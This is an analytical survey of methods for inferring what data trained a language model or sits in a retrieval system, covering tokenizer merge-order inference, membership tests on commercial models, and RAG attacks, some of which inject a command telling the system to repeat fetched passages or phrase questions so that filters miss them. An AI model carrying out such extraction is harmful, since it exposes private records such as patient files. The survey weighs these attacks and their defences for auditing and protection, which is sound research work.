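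An investigator who has the weights can avoid sampling. *WARP* compares a fine-tuned model with its base model by blending the two sets of weights in 15 steps. At each step, it measures how strongly example texts from each domain would push the blend towards the fine-tuned version. A small neural network, trained on models with known mixtures, then converts these measurements into estimates of each domain's share of the training data. The average error was 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2.

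The *WARP* experiments used 40 different mixtures for each dataset, so unlike LLMScan, they could show whether the estimates change with the true mixture. However, they covered only fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and the "domains" were categories such as news topics or the number of stars in a review. It is unclear whether the method would work on a large model trained in several stages.

### Categories, prompts and later training

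All these methods need a list of categories in advance and can't discover a source that isn't on it. The usual categories are also crude. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* notes that most researchers define a domain by where the text came from, although at least one group got better models by sorting text by topic. A finding that 80 per cent of the data is web pages, for example, doesn't separate medical forums from advertisements or pirated novels. LLMSurgeon is most accurate with broad categories like "web pages", which are the least informative to a rival or an auditor.

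The wording of the prompts can matter even more than the categories. For OLMo-1B, neutral prompts scored 94 per cent, but prompts in the style of an explanatory article scored 23. For Amber, explanatory prompts did better, scoring 92 per cent against 79 for neutral ones. Luo and colleagues sensibly recommend neutral prompts as the steadiest choice overall. But they knew which prompts worked for each model only because they already had the recipes. Someone examining an undisclosed corpus would get different answers from different prompts and couldn't tell which was most accurate.

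LLMScan contains no chat-tuned or closed models, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that extensive training after pretraining may shift a model's output away from its original mixture. Most people now use models with extensive training of this kind. Mansour and Heckel found that they could not sample chat models in the usual way, because these models respond to a single random token by offering to help.

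Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, avoided this problem by leaving out the formatting that marks a user's turn. They collected 256,000 texts from sixteen recent open models, using 36 short prompts with no topic. The models wrote about a wide range of subjects, but each family strongly favoured certain subjects or formats. Programming and mathematics made up 52 per cent of the output from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, compared with 23 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen and 20 per cent for DeepSeek. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

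Kwon and Zou suggest that such habits reflect the training data. In some sense they must, but it is much less clear that they reflect the pretraining mix. Religious text made up less than 0.05 per cent of GPT-OSS's output but 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek's. A share as low as GPT-OSS's would be odd in any large collection of web pages, so later training on code and mathematics probably accounts for at least part of the difference. GPT-OSS also wrote about law less than any other family, in under 0.2 per cent of its texts. Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse on legal benchmarks, so a model can evidently learn a subject and almost never write about it.

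The mixtures for these models are unpublished, so nobody outside the companies can check how far the output has drifted. Later training usually leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so the method in *Data Mixture Inference* avoids this problem. However, it recovers the mix of text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the mix used to train the model.

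## Inferring the data behind commercial models

Several companies that keep their models closed still publish their tokenizers, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their bills. A company often builds its tokenizer from a sample of the text it later uses to train the model, so an outsider can try to infer the data mixture from the tokenizer, without using the model's answers. As with the chat models, nobody outside the company can check the result.

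### Working back from the order of merges

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). A BPE tokenizer's training algorithm starts from single bytes and repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in its training text and merges it into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The published file lists the merges in order. *Data Mixture Inference* cites GPT-4o's 52nd merge, which joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair would probably not have come so early unless the text contained a lot of code.

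Suppose a company trains a tokenizer on English and German, and the first three merges are "th", "ch" and "ou". An outsider counts these pairs in samples of each language and gets the following (invented) figures per 1,000 pairs.

| Pair | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 2 |
| ch | 6 | 28 |
| ou | 12 | 1 |

Let α be the English share of the company's text. Because "th" came before "ch", it must have been at least as common in the mixture:

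30α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 6α + 28(1 − α),

so α is at least 0.52. Because "ch" came before "ou",

6α + 28(1 − α) ≥ 12α + 1(1 − α),

so α is at most about 0.82. Two comparisons have already narrowed the English share to between 52 and 82 per cent. A real file contains tens of thousands of merges, and each merged pair was at least as common as every other pair available at that step, so the limits soon become much tighter.

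The outsider's samples only resemble the company's text, so some of the inequalities will contradict each other. The linear program therefore allows violations and finds the shares with the smallest total violation.

In controlled tests, the researchers trained 100 tokenizers on random mixtures for each type of mixture. For mixtures of five languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guessing. The error was larger, about 1.3 points, for five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, because these share most of their vocabulary.

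Those tests used samples from the same collections as the tokenizers' training text. When the researchers trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points. Anyone studying a commercial tokenizer has a similar problem because they don't know which pages the company used. An error of 1.7 points is still small enough to estimate roughly how much of the training text is in each language.

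### Estimates for GPT, Claude and Llama

The researchers applied the method to tokenizers released up to mid-2024. They estimated that GPT-3.5's training text was 63 per cent code and only 3 per cent non-English. The estimated non-English share rose to 39 per cent for GPT-4o, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1 per cent. The tokenizer of the first two Claude generations looked much like GPT-3.5's, with 58 per cent code and 4 per cent non-English text.

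Some of the language estimates fit what the companies had announced. OpenAI had presented GPT-4o as more multilingual than its predecessors, and the five languages that Mistral listed for its models were the top five in the estimate. The estimates for kinds of English text are more doubtful. Meta published the percentages of its training data mix for the first LLaMA model, so the estimates for that model can be compared with them.

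| Source | Estimate from LLaMA's tokenizer | Published recipe for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 11.3 | 82.0 |
| Books | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 8.0 | 2.5 |

The researchers suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on text that included more books than the model's training data. That is possible, but the method may instead overestimate the share of books. It put that share at between 7 and 26 per cent for every tokenizer they studied, including GPT-2's, whose developers had not deliberately included any books. Without knowing what text Meta used for the tokenizer, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

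Llama 3 shows that a tokenizer's training data can have a different mix of languages from the model's. Meta took GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges and added 27,744 more. The text used to learn the new merges was an estimated 48 per cent non-English, whereas Meta reported that just over 5 per cent of the model's pretraining data was non-English. Meta probably chose multilingual text to fill gaps in the older vocabulary.

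### Tokenizers in use in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a merge-order estimate for a commercial tokenizer first released in 2025 or 2026, but companies reuse tokenizers for years. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* says that these open-weight models use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer and describes their training data as mostly English. The estimate that 39 per cent of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English therefore applies to a tokenizer still in use in 2025, but it may be far off for the training data of the models that use it.

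*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that contain more than two Chinese characters. The researchers classed 773 of them, or 47 per cent, as polluted, mostly with phrases from gambling and pornography sites. The figure was 1 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.2 per cent for DeepSeek's. OpenAI's later models, up to GPT-5, use the same vocabulary as GPT-4o.

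Zhang and colleagues found no such tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and suggested that the older training text may have been clean. However, if only 3 per cent of that text was non-English, few Chinese phrases of any kind would have been common enough to become tokens.

They also tried to estimate a token's frequency from its position in the vocabulary. They trained tokenizers on open datasets, plotted frequency against position and fitted upper and lower limits. They estimated that pages related to one adult-film performer's name made up about 0.5 per cent of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They could check the method on open datasets but could not verify this estimate. The estimated share of pages also depends on how often each page repeats the phrase, and one news page in a public dataset contained the same gambling phrase 67 times.

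GPT-4o could explain only 44 per cent of the polluted tokens, compared with 88 per cent of normal Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues think the phrases were in the pretraining data but received little attention in later training. OpenAI may also have filtered out much of this text after building the tokenizer, in which case less of it reached the model than one would infer from the vocabulary.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* argues that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites. The post uses the open gpt-oss weights to find tokens with an unusual embedding norm, which measures the size of the numbers that represent a token inside the model. A reader objected that this norm mixes many factors and is not conclusive, but the objection does not affect the more direct evidence that GPT-5 could translate some of the phrases.

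Anthropic has not published a tokenizer since Claude 2's, and it changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*). Outsiders can still use a counting service to learn how many tokens a text becomes. They could estimate the mix of languages in the tokenizer's training data from how compactly it encodes each language, but in the controlled tests of *Data Mixture Inference*, a similar baseline method was typically off by about 10 percentage points for five languages.

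### Which websites went into a tokenizer

A tokenizer can also reveal individual sources. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du et al., 2025) mentions that OpenAI's tokenizers contain a token that comes from one Reddit user's data. For example, a string might need 1,000 occurrences to become a token, and occur 400 times on one website and 700 times in the rest of the corpus. It would then become a token only if the company included that website. A common word would pass the threshold without the website, so finding it in the tokenizer is not evidence that the website was included.

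Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, build a test on this idea. They train 8 to 20 shadow tokenizers on random halves of a pool of websites and note which tokens appear in few of these tokenizers. They then measure how much of a website's text the target tokenizer encodes with those rare tokens, and compare the result with that of shadow tokenizers trained without that site.

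The benchmark has 4,133 websites, half of them in the target's training text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the test identified 37 per cent of the included sites and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. Its AUC was 0.875, meaning that a randomly chosen included site scored higher than a randomly chosen excluded one 87.5 per cent of the time. Tong and colleagues' best method scored 0.771 and needed 96 shadow tokenizers. Smaller vocabularies leaked less because they hold fewer rare strings.

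In these experiments, the attacker drew its shadow data from the same pool as the target's data. Nobody outside OpenAI has such a pool for GPT-4o's tokenizer. Tong and colleagues report that the tokenizers of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also contain distinctive tokens, but a rare string may have come from a copy on another site, so even a distinctive token suggests, but doesn't prove, that a particular site was in the training data.

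Tokenizers are hard to protect because they leak different facts about their training data in different ways. Shuffling the merge order should make the data mixture much harder to recover, but Jain and colleagues still inferred membership with an AUC of 0.71. Removing rare tokens lowered the AUC to about 0.59, but it meant dropping roughly 115,000 tokens, which makes encoding less compact.

*Train It and Forget It* (2025) proposes running tokenizers without the merge list. This would hide the merge order only if the company also renumbered the tokens, since token numbers usually follow that order.

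### A membership test on closed models

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, test single texts using only a model's answers. Commercial services often hide token probabilities, so the researchers estimate them. For each word in a text, they give the model everything before that word, ask for the next word ten times, and measure how close the answers are to the real one. They do this for the text alone, after seven texts presumed to be in the training data (members), and after seven presumed not to be (non-members). The score is

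S = (LLₙ − LLₘ) / LL₀,

where each LL is an average log-probability per word, with non-member texts in front (n), with member texts in front (m), or with nothing (0). Since LL₀ is negative, S is high when the non-member texts make the target harder to predict than the member texts do.

The test found 42 per cent of members on average, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of non-members. The table shows how the percentage of members found varied between models. It also shows the percentages for an older method, SimMIA, both as Yi and Li (2026) reported them in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* and as Niu and colleagues found them in a rerun.

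| Model | New test | SimMIA, as Yi and Li reported it | SimMIA, rerun by Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 22.1 | 51.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 29.2 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 67.3 | 21.2 | 37.2 |

The gap between 51.3 and 6.2 per cent for the same method on the same model is a reason to distrust all the figures in the table. Each experiment used only 120 members and 120 non-members, minus those set aside as context, so the 5 per cent threshold depends on about five texts. In the rerun, a variant of SimMIA that counts only exact matches found 73 per cent of members on GPT-5-Chat, more than the new test did.

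The ground truth is a bigger problem, because the member texts cover events about nine years older than those in the non-member texts. Yi and Li built the test set from Wikipedia, counting texts about events of 2015 and 2016 as members and texts about events from March to September 2025 as non-members. These labels are a sensible guess, since developers routinely train on Wikipedia and cannot train on events that have not happened yet.

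A model trained on many newspaper reports about a 2016 election will predict a Wikipedia sentence about it fairly well, even if that page was not in the data. The test could therefore be detecting whether the model's training data covered the event. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work showing that differences of this kind explain some reported successes of membership tests.

Results on open models support the same conclusion. Yi and Li tested SimMIA on models trained on the Pile, using members and non-members from the same kinds of source, and its AUC on general web pages was between 0.52 and 0.57. Methods with access to the model's probabilities did little better.

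The test also needs context examples that are correctly labelled and similar to the text being tested. On an open model, swapping three of the seven texts in each group lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Correctly labelled examples from GitHub gave an AUC of only 0.57 on Wikipedia texts. Someone testing for a novel would need other novels already known to be in or out of the training data.

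Each text took roughly 1,000 requests. The full experiment cost $267 on GPT-5-Chat, $241 on Claude and $78 on Gemini. GPT-5-Chat and Claude each cost about a dollar per text, which is cheap for checking one disputed article but expensive for surveying a corpus.

### From single texts to a dataset

Pooling membership results to estimate a whole mixture worked poorly for Luo and colleagues, but an auditor might have a narrower question, such as what fraction of a publisher's articles is in the training data. If the test flags a fraction p of the articles, finds a fraction t of true members and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of members is

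s = (p − f) / (t − f).

Suppose 30 per cent of the articles were in Claude's data. With t = 0.221 and f = 0.05, the test would flag about 10 per cent of them, and the formula would return 30 per cent. An auditor who used the average t of 0.42 instead would estimate 14 per cent. The correct t for news articles on a closed model is unknown, because measuring it requires articles that somebody can confirm were or were not in the model's data.

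Accusations about individual texts are riskier still. If one in ten of the tested texts was in the training data, a test with the average true-positive and false-positive rates would correctly flag 4.2 per cent of all texts and wrongly flag 4.5 per cent, so more than half of its positives would be false.

### Cases in deployed products

The clearest examples from real products come from OpenAI's published vocabulary file, in which outsiders found traces of spam sites and of a Reddit user without recovering any documents. There seems to be no well-documented incident in which an outsider learned only the structure of the private files an assistant answers from. The obvious candidate would be a list of the files behind a custom chatbot. File names such as "redundancies_2027" could be damaging by themselves, but an attacker who can list files will usually try to read them too, and whoever reports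 the incident would then probably describe it as a leak of content.

### Audit or attack

Most of these researchers call their methods attacks and recommend them for audits. *Data Mixture Inference* proposes checking for copyright problems and under-represented languages, and notes that a recovered mixture could help attackers decide which kinds of data to target with membership tests. Yi and Li add data contamination to the list of checks, where a model has trained on the questions later used to evaluate it. Copyright owners also have an interest in these methods, and Tong and colleagues point to the lawsuit that Reddit filed against Anthropic in June 2025 over the alleged use of its users' data.

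Developers have a commercial reason to keep their training data secret. *Data Mixture Inference* describes pretraining data as a trade secret and says that choosing the proportions of different kinds of data takes extensive experiments that few organisations can afford. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss, but OpenAI's announcement described its training data only as text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

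Niu and colleagues say people should use their test only for authorised audits, controlled research and privacy evaluations. But they also explain how an external auditor could run it without access to the training data. Requiring authorisation would rule out many of the audits that make such a test valuable, since a company willing to authorise one could also answer the question directly.

Mandatory disclosure would answer some of these questions without inference. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Providers have to name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources, such as licensed, user and synthetic data. For scraped text, they have to list the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule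 for small companies. Providers can give the total size of their training data in broad bands.

The template does not require providers to disclose the share of each source or language, so they can comply and still keep their data mixture secret. The owner of a large news site may be able to find the site in the list, but the owner of a small blog probably can't.

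## Finding which documents and topics a retrieval system holds

Membership tests are easier to check on retrieval systems than on closed models, because a researcher can put a random part of a public collection into a store and know which documents are present. Retrieval systems are also easier to attack, because the model receives a document's text whenever the search fetches it.

An outsider may want to confirm that the hospital holds a particular document, such as Mrs Weber's biopsy report, or may just want to know what the document store contains.

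### Questions that only one document can answer

The Interrogation Attack, introduced in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts from the text of the document. One language model writes 30 yes-or-no questions about its details and a short description of its subject. The description goes in front of every question, so that the search will fetch the document if it is there. A second model reads the document and supplies the correct answers. The attacker then puts the questions to the target system and calculates

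S = (1/n) · Σ (cᵢ − λuᵢ),

where n is the number of questions, cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct, uᵢ is 1 if the system says it does not know, and λ is the penalty for not knowing.

Suppose λ is 0.5. If the hospital's store holds the biopsy report, the assistant might answer 26 of the 30 questions correctly and decline two, which gives a score of 0.83. Without the report, it might answer nine correctly and decline 18, which gives a score of 0. Many operators tell their assistants to admit when the documents don't contain an answer, which reduces invented answers but also makes a missing document easier to detect.

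The attacker sets the cut-off score using similar documents known to be absent from the system. A rival hospital could use its own patients' reports. If 5 per cent of those score above 0.6, a cut-off of 0.6 should wrongly flag about 5 per cent of absent documents as present.

The researchers tested the attack on four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and three collections of scientific and medical papers. From each collection, they used 1,000 documents that were in the retrieval system and 1,000 that were not. The AUC was between 0.93 and 0.995. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the attack found between 26 and 91 per cent of the documents the system held. It did worst where the model could answer many of the questions from general knowledge.

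The questions also look ordinary. A commercial filter flagged 5 per cent of them, compared with 12.6 per cent of genuine questions to a medical chatbot. Older attacks tend to ask outright whether a text is in the store or tell the model to repeat what it has fetched. GPT-4o, when asked to look for this kind of probing, caught more than 90 per cent of the queries from five of six older attacks, but only 1.2 per cent of the new questions.

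### Exams, entailment and answer length

A system that guesses will get half of all yes-or-no questions right, so *E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a 28-question exam that mixes true-or-false, single-choice, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank items. The questions cover details that are hard to guess, such as numbers, names, definitions and section titles. Random guessing would earn between 16 and 19 points on a weighted average out of 100, and the cut-off for judging a document present is 62.2. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the exam detected more than 97 per cent of the documents that were present in eleven of twelve combinations of model and collection, and 91 per cent in the other.

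In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) ask fewer but broader questions. A small model checks whether each statement in an answer follows from the document's text. A question counts in favour of membership if at least one statement does, and against it if the system declines to answer. Accuracy levels off after about five to ten questions.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the Interrogation Attack with only five questions, and it found almost nothing when false alarms were limited to 1 per cent. This comparison is unfair because a system that guesses will get all five yes-or-no questions right one time in 32, or about 3 per cent of the time, so even requiring a perfect score can't keep false alarms below 1 per cent. With its usual 30 questions, the Interrogation Attack had a higher AUC than the entailment method in all twelve combinations that both papers tested, although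 the search software differed. The entailment method's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries. It is also cheaper, but Nguyen and colleagues estimate that both methods cost well under one cent per document, not counting the cost of writing the questions.

*BudgetLeak* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a setting that caps the length of an answer. The attacker sends the same question 14 times, with limits from 10 to 270 tokens, and measures how closely each answer matches a text the attacker already holds. The match improves faster with length if that text is in the store. In one version, the attacker builds a shadow retrieval system with the same components and similar data, and trains a small neural network to recognise the pattern. The other version sorts a batch of candidate texts into two clusters and treats the better-matching cluster as present in the store. This presumably works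 only if the batch contains plenty of texts that are in the store and plenty that are not.

Li and colleagues call this black-box access, but Nguyen and colleagues call it grey-box because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users set a length limit. The missing setting may not matter much, since a length limit normally just cuts an answer off. An attacker could probably get similar measurements by cutting one full answer at 14 different points.

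The table compares the methods. The figures for the version with a shadow system cover five combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Queries per document | What the attacker needs besides the document | AUC | Present documents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation Attack | 30 | Similar documents known to be absent | 0.93–0.995 | 26–91% at 1% false alarms |
| Exam | 28 | Examples known to be present and absent, or the published cut-off and weights | 0.98–1.00 | 91–99.8% at 1% false alarms |
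| Entailment | 5 | Examples known to be present and absent | 0.76–0.99 | 31–91% at 1% false alarms |
| Length limit with shadow system | 14 | Control of the limit, the same components and similar data | 0.89–0.997 | 2–43% at 0.1% false alarms |
| Length limit with clustering | 14 | Control of the limit and a batch of candidates | 0.69–0.98 | 0.1–19% at 0.1% false alarms |

The third column matters for a real attacker. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker has the candidate document and nothing else from the store, yet they choose their cut-off using a sample of documents that they already know to be in the store or absent from it. The Interrogation Attack needs only absent documents to choose its cut-off, and these are much easier to find.

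### From public collections to private files

The ground truth in these experiments is much better than in the tests on closed models, where members and non-members differed in age. When Nguyen and colleagues switched off the search as a check, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, which is close to chance. This is good evidence that the present and absent documents were otherwise alike.

Private files could be easier to detect in a retrieval system than published papers. A model can't answer questions about a particular patient's biopsy from general knowledge, so correct answers would be stronger evidence that the system holds the biopsy report.

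The Interrogation Attack was evaluated on collections from which near-duplicates of the absent documents had been removed. A hospital's files, however, contain drafts, follow-up reports and standard letters that resemble one another. If an outsider holds the first draft of a memo and the store contains only the final version, any of these tests could easily report the draft as present.

The type of record also affects how well an attack works. When Li and colleagues ran the Interrogation Attack on conversations between patients and doctors, its AUC was only 0.82 with a LLaMA model. Such conversations probably contain fewer facts unique to one record than scientific abstracts do.

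### One suspicion or ten thousand candidates

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few of the candidates are present. Suppose a test finds 90 per cent of present documents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of absent ones. An outsider runs it on 10,000 documents, of which 1 per cent, or 100, are in the store. The test flags 90 of those 100, but also 495 of the 9,900 absent documents. Only 90 of the 585 positive results, about 15 per cent, are correct. In general, the proportion of correct positives is

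πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of candidates that are present, t is the share of present documents the test finds, and f is the false-alarm rate.

A positive result from this test multiplies the odds that a document is present by t/f, or 18. If an insurer has a copy of Mrs Weber's report and thinks there is an even chance that this hospital holds it, the odds rise from 1:1 to 18:1, a probability of about 95 per cent. A document from the long list starts at 1:99 and reaches only 18:99, or about 15 per cent. The test can therefore be good enough to confirm a well-founded suspicion about one document and still be nearly useless for mapping a whole store.

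A lower false-alarm rate makes far more of the positives correct. At 0.5 per cent false alarms, Guan and colleagues' exam found between 82 and 99.8 per cent of present documents, so between 62 and 67 per cent of its positives would be correct on the same list. With a shadow system, the length-limit method found 43 per cent of patient conversations at 0.1 per cent false alarms. About 81 per cent of its positives would be correct, but it would miss 57 of the 100 present documents. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it found only 1.6 per cent, and most of its positives would again be wrong. These rates are uncertain because 0.1 per cent corresponds to one false alarm among 1,000 absent documents.

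Testing the flagged documents a second time would raise the proportion of positives that are correct from 15 to 77 per cent if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't. An absent document that passes the first test because its contents are common knowledge, or because the store holds a near-copy, will tend to pass again.

An outsider who only wants to know how many of the candidates are present can subtract the expected false alarms, as an auditor could when estimating a publisher's share of a training set. This estimate is unreliable when few of the candidates are present. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.5 per cent instead of the assumed 5, the estimate would be 1.6 per cent instead of 1. The Interrogation Attack would also take 300,000 queries, and the entailment method 50,000. Above all, an outsider can't use these tests to discover a document that nobody outside has seen.

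### Charting a store of unknown contents

Someone without a list of candidates can use each answer to choose the next question. In *Pirates of the RAG*, Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues start with a single common word. Their software keeps a list of topics, each with a relevance score. In every round it picks three topics, favouring those with high scores, and a small language model writes a text about them. The software adds a command to this text telling the target system to repeat the passages it has fetched. It saves any new passages and extracts further topics from them.

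A topic's relevance score falls when it leads to passages the attacker already has. A new topic starts with the highest score currently on the list, so the attacker gives more attention to topics found while the attack is going well than to those found near the end. The attack stops when every score reaches zero.

Di Maio and colleagues tested this on three stores of 1,000 passages each. The table shows the share of passages that the search fetched at least once.

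| Store | After 300 rounds | At the end | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient–doctor conversations | 56% | 96% | 4,305 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 35% | 90% | 9,805 |
| Biomedical texts | 33% | 94% | 8,155 |

The last passages take the most work. In the medical store, the first 1,420 rounds reached 87 per cent, and almost 2,900 more rounds added only nine points. Real stores can be much larger, and if the effort grows in proportion to size, exploring 100,000 passages this thoroughly would take at least 430,000 rounds. A real attacker also can't see the percentages in the table, and has to use the growing number of repeats to estimate how much is left.

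Injected commands make an attack easier to catch, because filters can look for them. The attack in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses only ordinary-looking questions. The attacker usually knows the store's general subject, such as medicine. A language model lists concepts that are close to the subject but different from one another, then writes a question about one of them. If the system declines or gives an unrelated answer, the attack software becomes less likely to choose similar concepts again.

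After a useful answer, the software looks for a new concept that is fairly close to the answer but as far as possible from the question that produced it. Questions to the hospital's assistant could move from warfarin to bleeding risks and then to preparation for surgery. When the system declines to answer or repeats earlier material, the software starts again from another concept. Refusals also suggest which subjects the store doesn't cover.

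Wang and colleagues report that they extracted more than 91 per cent of text chunks despite filters on both questions and answers. Their main results measure efficiency, so the figure probably means that about nine in ten of the passages their questions fetched were new and yielded information. It is unlikely to be a share of the whole store, because their medical dataset has 112,000 rows and they assume a limited number of queries.

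The best evidence that an outsider can find almost everything a retrieval system holds comes from small document stores and from an attack that filters have a good chance of detecting. Listing only the main topics requires much less coverage, and a few hundred questions could well be enough. But the outsider would probably miss a subject that appears in only a handful of documents, such as an unannounced drug trial.

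### Hiding the document that a query resembles

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, propose a defence called Mirabel. It relies on the fact that a membership question usually resembles one stored document far more than any other. The search already calculates how similar a query is to every document. Leaving out the highest score, these similarities roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of n scores from such a curve should rarely exceed

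τ = μ + σ · ( √(2 ln n) + c / √(2 ln n) ),

where c is 2.97 if the operator accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of queries. For 10,000 documents, the limit is about five standard deviations above the mean. If the closest document exceeds it, the software hides that document and answers from the next closest ones. The attacker then gets much the same answer whether the document is in the store or not, with no refusal to give the defence away.

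In Choi and colleagues' tests, the defence cut the Interrogation Attack's accuracy on the three collections from 90, 88 and 75 per cent to 51, 51 and 58, where guessing would give 50. It did little harm to ordinary answers drawn from Wikipedia. The share containing the right answer fell from 27 to 25 per cent on one set of questions and from 73 to 70 per cent on another. Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several places, so losing one passage may not affect the answer.

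In a hospital, though, a doctor who asks about Mrs Weber's biopsy is also asking about one document, and Mirabel would probably hide the report the doctor needs. When Nguyen and colleagues tried Mirabel on the genuine questions that come with the three collections, it flagged between 52 and 88 per cent of them, rather than 5 per cent. Choi and colleagues' own results for the Interrogation Attack imply false alarms on 23 to 30 per cent of other queries, although some of those queries were attack questions about documents the system did not hold.

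### Adding noise and limiting exposure

Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee, but so far it has made answers much less accurate. Choi and colleagues added noise to the model's choice of each next token, with a total ε of 2 spread over 20 questions for the Interrogation Attack. The share of ordinary responses containing the right answer fell from 27 to 3 per cent on one set of questions and from 73 to 26 per cent on the other. They did not add noise to the choice of documents, so the guarantee doesn't cover the search itself.

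Their accuracy figures for the Interrogation Attack under this defence contradict each other. But they also measured the largest gap between the score distributions of present and absent documents, which limits how accurately any single cut-off can tell the two apart. That gap implies the attack could be right at most 54, 71 and 55 per cent of the time on the three collections. Mirabel gave similar or better protection, with limits of 55, 54 and 59 per cent.

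When Nguyen and colleagues added noise with an ε of 0.1, the five-question Interrogation Attack did little better than guessing, but the entailment method still had an AUC between 0.84 and 0.92. One noisy answer was no longer a proper sentence but still contained the word "unrelated", which was the document's main finding about caffeine and infertility.

A real guarantee of 0.1 per answer would limit the AUC over five answers to

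exp(0.5) / (1 + exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.62.

The noise therefore can't have provided that guarantee. The ε may have applied to each token, in which case it would add up quickly over a whole answer. An operator who sees a small ε in a product description needs to know whether it covers a token, an answer or a user's whole history.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest limiting how much a user can learn about one document over time. If a user's questions keep retrieving the same document within a short period, the system could ask for stronger authentication, give vaguer answers or temporarily refuse to answer. They have not tested this. The limit could restrict a doctor who asks five questions about one report while preparing for an appointment, and an attacker could avoid it by spreading the questions over several days.

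A limit per document would also miss someone who explores the store by fetching many documents a few times each. To detect this, the operator would have to count how many different documents each account has reached. Di Maio and colleagues expect a limit on queries to slow an attack but not stop it. At 100 rounds a day, their software would need three days to reach at least a third of each test store, and 43 to 98 days to finish.

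Restricting the search to documents the user has permission to read would protect the hospital better against outsiders. A patient could not use questions to confirm or map what is in other patients' files, because the search would exclude those files. The restriction would not stop an employee with legitimate access to the whole store from doing so.

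## Rebuilding a hidden knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is easier to explore than a store of separate documents, because an answer about one entity tends to name its neighbours.

Liu and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in August 2025. They built one store from 5,000 Enron emails and another from 5,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and connected each to three systems: ordinary RAG, Microsoft's GraphRAG, and LightRAG, a faster open-source alternative. They sent each system 250 requests for entities and relations, with each of three language models writing the answers. Targeted requests mentioned, for example, a disease, while untargeted ones began with text unrelated to the data. The table shows the percentages of fetched entities and fetched relations that appeared in the answers, each as a range across the three models.

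| Store | System | Targeted: entities / relations | Untargeted: entities / relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Ordinary RAG | 23–24 / 13–14 | 7–10 / 0–1 |
| Conversations | Microsoft's GraphRAG | 40–69 / 34–72 | 21–73 / 14–68 |
| Conversations | LightRAG | 26–41 / 28–34 | 25–31 / 18–23 |
| Emails | Ordinary RAG | 7–10 / 3–6 | 5–10 / 1–3 |
| Emails | Microsoft's GraphRAG | 52–74 / 41–74 | 28–68 / 20–67 |
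| Emails | LightRAG | 50–61 / 44–60 | 43–62 / 34–37 |

The graph systems leaked more entities and relations in every row, partly because they give the model a ready-made list of both, whereas ordinary RAG gives it passages from which it must extract them. The difference between systems also depended on what the attacker targeted. Microsoft's GraphRAG leaked between 542 and 727 phone numbers, addresses and similar details from the emails, while ordinary RAG leaked about 50. When the target was named diseases in the conversations, all three systems leaked around 200 items.

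Liu and colleagues also conclude that graph systems leak less of the original text, but the support for this is much weaker. Across all the tests, ordinary RAG repeated 122 passages of source text, Microsoft's GraphRAG repeated 376, and LightRAG repeated 654. Ordinary RAG probably repeated so few because the requests asked for lists of entities, not for passages. The graph systems repeated thousands of passages, but nearly all came from the descriptions that a language model had written for each entity and relation.

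The percentages above are shares of what the search fetched, not of the whole graph. After 50 targeted requests to Microsoft's GraphRAG, the researchers had seen about 5 per cent of all the entities in the conversation graph, and after 250 they had seen about 27 per cent, or roughly 3,300 of 12,283. They had written the requests in advance, so they didn't use earlier answers to choose later requests.

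### Following the links

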